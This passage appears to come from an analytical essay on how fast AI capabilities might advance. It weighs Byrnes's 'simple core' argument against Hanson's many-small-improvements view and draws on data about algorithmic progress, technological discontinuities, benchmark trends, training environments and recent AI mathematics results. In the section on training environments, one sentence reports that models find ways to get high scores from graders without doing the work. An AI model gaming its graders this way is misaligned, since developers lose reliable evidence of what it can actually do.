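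### A simple method that nobody has found

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that language models lack it. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome. And people invented farming, computers and rockets without evolving a new kind of brain for each.

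Byrnes guesses that someone who understood this algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Once such systems were clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He is much less confident about when anyone will find the algorithm, and says "probably 5 to 25 years".

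The history of language models looks very different. Developers have improved them through years of research and huge increases in computing power. Byrnes thinks this history has little bearing on his argument, for three reasons:

- Learning algorithms differ in how much they gain from extra computing power, so the trend for one kind does not predict the trend for another.
- Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know.
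- A brain-like AI could not borrow human understanding in this way, and would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did. It would therefore look unimpressive until most of the hard research was over. Byrnes thinks a design that could climb to the human level would need little further work to climb past it.

His example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained without grammatical text would not create a grammatical language.

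This position is consistent but hard to test. If language models improve slowly, Byrnes can say they are the wrong kind of AI, and if brain-like AI shows no progress, he expected that too. He does make one risky prediction, that language models will never do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In parts of mathematics and computer science, language models have already passed the limit he describes by finding proofs that nobody knew. But a verifier could check those answers, so they may not be strong evidence about running a company.

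Byrnes also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he was writing in 2025. He points out that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution. So far the example does not support his point, because Alpöge's 2026 proof in Lean is far too long for a person to read. But formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and somebody may yet find a short one.

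The best objection seems to be one from a commenter on Byrnes's post, because it applies even if Byrnes is right about the brain. Before anyone has the full algorithm, somebody will have a worse version. A version a thousand times less efficient than the brain could still run in a large data centre. The commenter expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would make the change even more gradual. Simple ideas can also take a long time to get working. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took many years to develop.

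Byrnes answers that something specific would have to hold the new systems back even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think what it would be. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for it in the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain. The commenter suggests that efficiency itself would hold the systems back, since closing a thousandfold gap would take a while. Such a delay seems at least as likely as Byrnes's estimate of two years or less, given how long researchers have taken to make other learning methods efficient.

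### Hanson's case for many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, doubts that such a core exists. He thinks ability consists mostly of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, each useful in a narrow range of tasks, which people acquire one at a time and in many places. If so, no single insight would make an AI good at everything, and no single project could get far ahead, because it would depend on others' improvements.

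Yudkowsky gives a rough version of this position in the 2013 paper, where *k* is only slightly above 1. A new AI would add little to the work of more than seven billion people, so growth would speed up gradually as AIs became cheaper and more numerous. Hanson still expected fast growth eventually, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. He also thought the first AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than work on such copies.

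Byrnes rejects the idea that each domain needs its own research. He thinks nobody will have to adapt AI to a new job, whereas many economists expect people to do that work and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. Similarly, a person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

But a few hours of practice is enough to learn to operate the robot because the operator gets immediate feedback by seeing where the arm has gone. A doctor with the same brain would need many patients and many years to learn by practice which drugs slow lung disease. So even if Byrnes is right that one design can learn any job, Hanson could still be right that somebody has to collect much of the knowledge separately in each domain.

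Language models give some support to both cases. One training method has produced systems that can write code, translate and discuss medicine, which is hard to explain if every ability needs its own invention. But those systems got their knowledge from a vast amount of text, which records what people learned piece by piece over centuries.

### How much experiment would remain

| Argument | What would have to be true | What would still need testing |
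|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Each redesign makes the next one possible without much more effort, and each round is short | Whether each redesign works |
| Unused evidence | Existing data can already separate the theories that matter | Any theories that fit the data equally well |
| Evolution | A small change to an AI's design can help in many domains, and developers can find it in far fewer trials than evolution needed | The candidate designs |
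| A simple method | The brain's algorithm is simple, needs little computing power and is of little use until it is nearly complete | New designs, in short and inexpensive training runs |

None of the four arguments eliminates experiment. Yudkowsky's webcam example comes closest, but even there the AI has only thought of the right theory, not confirmed it. The arguments from self-improvement and from a simple method depend on tests being quick and inexpensive. If Byrnes is right that a full training run would take a couple of weeks on a few chips, researchers could try many designs in a year, and progress could be very fast even if they learned only by trial and error.

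Only the argument from unused evidence is directly about what an AI could do in other domains. The other three are about building more capable AI, and all of them could be right even if drug trials still took as long as they do now. Byrnes says the first superintelligence would not already know everything. If it were asked about cryptocurrency and its training had never covered the subject, it might spend a day reading and trying out the code, and then know more than any human expert. It could learn that fast because running code, unlike running a drug trial, produces results in seconds.

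## What past measurements show about the pace of progress

If progress takes many rounds of testing, most measures of a technology should rise in small steps, but if one good idea can replace much of that work, some should jump. Researchers have looked for both patterns in the history of software, older technologies such as ships and explosives, and the test scores of AI models.

### Better methods and better hardware

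Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computing power, or a better result with the same amount. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the likely course of AI, made an early attempt to measure it in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which collected records from logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning.

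The best chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Faster computers seemed to account for roughly half of the gain. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold. Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year even when Grace's sources ran every version on the same modern hardware. Programs that solve logic problems improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions.

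Overall, better methods contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly small, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

This looks like ordinary science, though how smooth a curve looks depends partly on the scale. For example, each time a chess program doubles in speed, it examines twice as many positions but gains only a fixed number of Elo points. Grace also warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about. Human researchers did all of this work, and Grace thinks superhuman AI would probably be more productive, so the old rates are weak evidence about what would happen after AGI.

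The large contribution from hardware is also hard to interpret. A faster computer runs the finished program faster, but it also lets researchers test more ideas. The second effect would be evidence that testing had been holding researchers back, but Grace's figures don't separate the two effects.

### How often technologies jump

Grace later worked with colleagues at the research group AI Impacts on a broader survey of sudden progress, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020. The survey measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two points a year. A new record of 800 would mean a hundred years of progress in five, so it would be 95 years early. The group calls a jump a discontinuity if it comes at least ten years early, and a large discontinuity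 if it comes at least a hundred years early.

The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century's worth of progress. About a third of the trends contained at least one. That share is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the group deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to have them. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average.

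*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, of which nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Planes improved steadily from 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

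A jump on a graph therefore doesn't prove that anyone skipped the experiments. Alcock and Brown benefited from sixteen years of trial and error with planes. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten, followed several failed attempts and worked for about a month, and a lasting replacement took eight more years. With high-temperature superconductors, the surprise came from experiments. Physicists had understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C), but by 1987 they had found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin.

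AI could cross a threshold in the same way. If an AI can do nine of a job's ten parts, a company may still need a person for the tenth. A small improvement at the tenth part could then greatly affect employment, even though the AI had improved gradually at every part.

The survey also gives some support to Christiano's argument that jumps are more likely in things nobody is trying hard to improve. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but ran at a loss for years. Penicillin was far more useful, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis when doctors began using it.

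Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

Only two of the trends were about AI, image recognition and the rating of the best chess program, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. The image recognition program AlexNet became famous for beating its rivals in 2012, but it was only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years old.

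### More research for each improvement

Steady progress can also take more and more research to maintain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of several industries with the research that went into them. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

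This counts against the idea that progress speeds up further progress, since chip designers had better and better computers to work with and still needed more people. But it doesn't show that slow experiments were why they needed them. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their figure combines the cost of thinking with the cost of equipment. The need for more effort may have come from running out of easy ideas or from tests becoming more expensive.

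An AI developer could add researchers much faster than a chip maker can by copying AIs that do research, provided it had enough computing power for the copies to test their ideas.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

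Researchers took a small modern language model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computing power. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network called an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain. Adding estimates from other studies for the improvements they couldn't test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

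Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. The most important is the Transformer, a 2017 design that almost all language models now use. Suppose that as computing power *C* increases, an LSTM's avoidable error falls as *a* × *C*^(−*α*), and a Transformer's falls as *b* × *C*^(−*β*). Setting the two errors equal shows how many times less computing power the Transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with *C*:

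*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

The saving is the same at every scale if *α* and *β* are equal, and it grows with scale if *β* is larger. For example, if *α* is three quarters of *β*, using ten thousand times as much computing power makes the saving ten times as large.

The researchers measured how quickly the error fell in small models and extended the trend to the amount of computing power typical of notable models in 2023:

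| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

Because these factors multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms. On that basis, the Transformer accounted for 72% of the gain, and the first two changes together accounted for 88%.

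Both sides can find support in the Transformer. It looks a lot like the single good idea that people who expect jumps have in mind, but much of its value appeared only as developers trained larger models over the following years.

The result also matters for how much computing power researchers need to judge a new method. If a method helps mainly in large training runs, a small test may make it look unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale, so a researcher with little computing power would discard them.

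Small tests have already misled AI researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments to work out how developers should divide computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text. They recommended too little text, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models tested. Correcting this mistake is the second change in the table. A much more intelligent researcher might have noticed the problem sooner, but would probably still have needed some larger runs to be sure.

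However, a researcher can learn more from the trend across several small models than from any one of them. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of no more than 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. But the researchers already knew which idea to examine and roughly how much it had turned out to help. Someone without that hindsight would have to run a series of models for each promising idea, then decide how much to trust the trend when extended to larger models.

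The estimate of 3,360 depends on extending the line a long way. LSTMs might have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them for large runs. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If their computing power had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that improve small runs, as academic labs do to some extent. An AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for such methods too.

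*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that the best models improved mostly because of greater computing power. Over the period studied, the computing power behind them grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. But the computing power needed to reach more modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This may seem to conflict with the slow progress Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues tested how well models predict text, whereas the later study looked at performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A developer could greatly improve a small model's benchmark results by choosing better training data, without using a much better learning algorithm.

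Large experiments have been important for the best models, but researchers have also found big improvements that don't need the largest machines. A company with a fixed supply of chips might still make rapid progress if its AI researchers were good at finding more such improvements.

### Whether reasoning models were a jump

The clearest recent change in the speed of AI progress came with reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

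In data up to September 1, 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The new trend line also started 4.7 points higher, at 137.3 compared with about 132.6 for the old one on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

This step was far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. The faster growth since then has mattered more than the initial step. The old trend would have reached about 144 by June 2026, but the new one had reached 162, which put AI almost three years ahead of the old trend.

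But ten years of progress is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. At the earlier rate, it would be about 64 points, while the best model of June 2026 is only 36 points above GPT-4, released in March 2023. The scale is also partly arbitrary, and a five-point step could matter very little or make a new kind of work possible. The index does show a clear change in the rate of progress, with a small step at the start.

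Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks whether AI progress has really sped up. The group fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and on two other measures. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't determine exactly how progress will continue.

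It is also unclear how much of the progress came from any one idea. Over the same few months, developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power to answer each question. This progress involved feedback, since reinforcement learning trains models on scored attempts. But programs could do the scoring quickly, so the episode doesn't support the view that AI progress has to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

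### Progress in different domains

An average score can rise quickly even when performance in some domains barely improves. In Epoch AI's report, the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and a program can easily check many of the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

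The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models have only five attempts to write working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits, which may explain the result. But the group had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared more domains using the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it from nine existing benchmarks. The absolute figures are now old, but the differences between domains are still informative:

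| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

Computer use was far behind the first group but improving at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. A large gap in ability can therefore mean a fairly short delay, and the lag will stay at about two years if the rates remain similar.

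Driving fits the gradual view better. It improved much more slowly than the other domains, as that view predicts for a skill that is dangerous to practise in the real world. But the driving data cover only one system, and METR had to measure driving differently.

Progress had not clearly stopped being exponential in any of the domains, which is some evidence against the idea that AI stalls as soon as it moves beyond mathematics and code. But even the science questions in this comparison have known answers, so answering them well does not show that a model can discover something new in a laboratory.

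The main limitation of almost all benchmark data is that they mostly compare domains where feedback is already quick and inexpensive, so they provide little evidence about domains where it is slow. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. A benchmark that took three months to grade each answer would be of little use to developers, so hardly anyone would build one.

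METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably range over several orders of magnitude. METR's own tests mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### One general ability or many

The gap between domains should matter less if skills transfer between them. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which at first seems to show that skills do transfer.

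Epoch AI used rank correlation to compare how different tests order AI models. The correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was typically 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's results on a mathematics test therefore predict its coding results almost as well as they predict its results on another mathematics test.

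Other researchers look for a single factor that could explain the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies with differing results. One found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, while another, of 29 models, found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

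But a common factor doesn't prove that skills transfer. Suppose a developer hires one team to train its models in mathematics and a separate team to train them in law, and nothing the models learn in one subject helps them in the other. Three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics, and 10, 30 and 50 in law. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all of the variation, because the two teams made progress at the same time.

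Real data have this problem too. Epoch AI cautions that correlations tend to be higher when a benchmark covers models from many years, because a much newer model is better at almost everything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, which is different from having many abilities. Neither the correlations nor the number of abilities shows whether training in one domain would improve performance in another.

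Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers are funding all of that work.

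A single component explained about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data. The next largest was much weaker, and several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly finds that most academic subjects stay close to a general ability, but several mathematics and physics subjects depart from it.

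A better test would be to give one of two identical copies of a model extra practice in mathematics, then compare both on a task such as planning biology experiments. Any difference would be due to transfer. Scores from finished commercial models can't isolate transfer, because developers change many things at once and seldom publish what they trained on.

Some of what a model learns on one task probably transfers to others. Early language models learned mainly by predicting ordinary text, yet beat specialised programs at many language tasks. But the transfer that matters most for slow domains is still uncertain.

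### Buying feedback for each domain

Developers' spending is another clue to the pace of progress. Much of today's reinforcement learning takes place in environments, simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program or another model can grade the result. For a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people who build or use these environments.

One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model has to turn a table of sales into a summary by region, and the grader compares its work with a correct version. Other environments imitate a travel site, a financial terminal or a company's software project. The first environments were for mathematics and code, and the set for office work is now growing quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, more than 35 companies have emerged to build such environments.

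Building a training environment for expense reports looks like the domain-by-domain work that the gradual view predicts, since nobody would need one if practice in mathematics were enough to teach a model to file them. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others, though this is one person's opinion and the founder sells environments. Even if transfer is strong, developers might pay for specialised practice because it improves a valuable product faster.

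Training is also gradual. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task on which it always fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start. As it improves, tasks that used to be impossible become useful for training, and developers can drop the ones that have become easy. Builders also have to test the graders, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. One founder said fixing this takes many rounds.

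But domain-by-domain work need not take decades. Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create, and different teams can build them at the same time. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. Even at $2,000 per task, that would pay for half a million tasks. If most office jobs need their own training, a rich company could cover many of them in a few years.

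This works only where developers can build a realistic environment and a reliable grader. A copy of a spreadsheet program can behave almost exactly like the original, because people wrote the original and know its rules. Nobody can yet simulate a patient that accurately, so in drug research developers would have to collect results from real people or hope that skills transfer from domains where they can buy practice environments.

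## Mathematics and games, where checking an answer is cheap

A computer can simulate a game of Go completely because the rules are the whole game, whereas a simulated patient leaves out things that matter. Mathematics is similar to Go, since a proof only has to follow from axioms and rules of logic that people have written down. In both domains, an AI can try something and find out whether it worked entirely on a computer.

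This makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model makes many attempts at the same problem, a verifier or the rules of the game determine each attempt's score, and the training procedure subtracts the average score from each score to get the attempt's weight. Suppose 4 attempts out of 64 pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.0625, so each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.9375 and each failed one a weight of −0.0625. The procedure makes the steps in positively weighted attempts more likely and the steps in negatively weighted ones less likely, and the adjusted model then tries again. A successful attempt may contain useless steps, but those steps also appear in failed attempts, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood tend to cancel over millions of attempts.

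### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. Its neural network looked at a position and produced a probability *p* for each possible move and a prediction *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore the position in 1,600 short simulations, which gave it a better set of move probabilities, *π*. At the end of the game the rules determined the actual result, *z*. Leaving out a small technical term, training then reduced

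(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where the sum covers all the possible moves. The first part is small when the network predicted the winner correctly. The second is smallest when its first guess matches what the search found. The network therefore learned to see at a glance what had previously taken a search, and the next search started from better guesses.

According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, those games would have taken about 12 years if played one after another. A professional who played ten games every day for forty years would play 146,000.

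The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games and trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and, after 72 hours, beat it by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to the 2016 version, by 89 games to 11.

This was a large jump, but it took an enormous number of trials. Better network designs also helped. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer type of network gained about 600 Elo points, and using one network for both outputs gained about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games, so the improved design learned far more from the same experience.

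It's also hard to say which part of this was experiment, because a Go program's lookahead is both a form of thinking and a way of trying out moves under the real rules.

### The count of solved problems

Until recently, progress on open problems in mathematics was slow. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of them, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier, and people had only just noticed.

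*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

If at most 31 were solved in those 34 years, the pace has risen at least 70-fold. The six months produced more than three decades of progress at the old rate, well over the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The ranking may exaggerate the change somewhat, because problems solved quickly have less time to collect mentions, so some successes from earlier decades would be left out. But this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 70.

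djbinder found no support for one possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim). Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A long list of counterexamples would have suggested fast trial and error, because a program can sometimes find one by trying a huge number of cases.

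The proportion was similar in the largest single release, on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI classed its results as full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and as solutions of special cases for another 27%.

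OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly price this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still very little for solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

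On December 4, OpenAI posted papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They show that a space can have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it when mathematicians do calculus on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one such example, and one example is enough to disprove the conjecture.

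### Three results and the work behind them

A wave can focus very sharply for an instant, but Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. His local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

People had already proved parts of this. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. According to Yang Liang's *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026, on the Chinese news site DoNews), the key step was a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed.

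Matrix multiplication shows more clearly how large a jump is. A square matrix is an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers, and the obvious way to multiply two of them takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Researchers had reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

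In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes how OpenAI's models settled the exponent of matrix multiplication in two months. In late September they brought it below 2.258, and on October 2 they reached 9/4, or 2.25, using a theory that Strassen had developed. Several researchers soon proved this bound independently. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. It shows that a faster method would let someone compress certain networks repeatedly until they needed fewer resources than the minimum that companion papers establish. OpenAI also proved in Lean that the exponent is 9/4.

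For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.371 gives about 3 billion operations and the new one gives 1 billion. Between 1969 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent by an average of about 0.008 a year, so the latest drop equals about 15 years of progress at that rate. But nearly all of the earlier progress came before 1990, when the exponent was already about 2.376. At the rate since then, the same drop would have taken roughly a thousand years. Human researchers had probably been improving a method that was close to its limit, and the AI found a different one. This looks much more like a single good idea than many small corrections.

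The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took longer and involved more human guidance. Its author, Alpöge, is a number theorist at Anthropic. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the work with Anthropic's model Claude runs from October 6 to November 16. The argument is based on a method that Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

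The proof relies heavily on earlier human discoveries. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of it. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, so probably nobody could have verified it without Lean.

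In all three cases the AI combined existing tools in new ways or added something to them. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who sent comments to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people leave much of what they know unused. But a mathematician who has the axioms and definitions is not missing any data, whereas a biologist often is.

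### How much the proof checker did

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI did not find these proofs the way the AlphaGo Zero comparison implies, by making a vast number of attempts and using Lean to reject the bad ones.

The model proved local smoothing first, and the Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI worked in the same order on an earlier set of ten results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that its model found the solutions with about $2,000 of computing, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised them. Only 42% of the 372 results from October came with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues also think the three-hour average rules out using thousands of AI agents on each problem.

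AI could also produce proofs that human judges considered good. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI answers to ten research problems. They gave passing grades on seven of the problems across four AI systems.

So the AI seems to have found most of these proofs by reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. This supports the view that intelligence can replace trials, since a few hours of thought on one problem involves far less trial and error than 4.9 million games. But the model first had to learn to reason this way. A model learns nothing from a problem on which it always fails, so it must have learned mainly from easier ones, and probably from a very large number of scored attempts. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October problems, which isn't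 enough to tell how much a verifier contributed in training.

What the model learned from easier problems carried over to unsolved problems. This is transfer within a domain, and it matters for the wider question because the trials need not be on the problem people want to solve.

Lean was still important for finding mistakes. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error, and that none had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues add that another 14 papers needed repairs, though they consider this normal for research at this level.

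Checking a proof used to be harder. Thomas Hales and colleagues spent about eleven years on a computer-checked version of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, and finished it in 2014. OpenAI needed a day for the local smoothing proof. AI has also made ordinary proofs quicker to check. The day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

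Feedback in mathematics therefore takes little time and effort partly because of AI. That weakens the gradual view, which tends to treat the time and effort needed for feedback as fixed. But AI may not be able to do the same in every field. Translating a proof into Lean is mental work, which AI is good at, whereas most of the delay in a drug trial comes from waiting for patients' bodies to respond.

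### Experiment made fast, or experiment avoided

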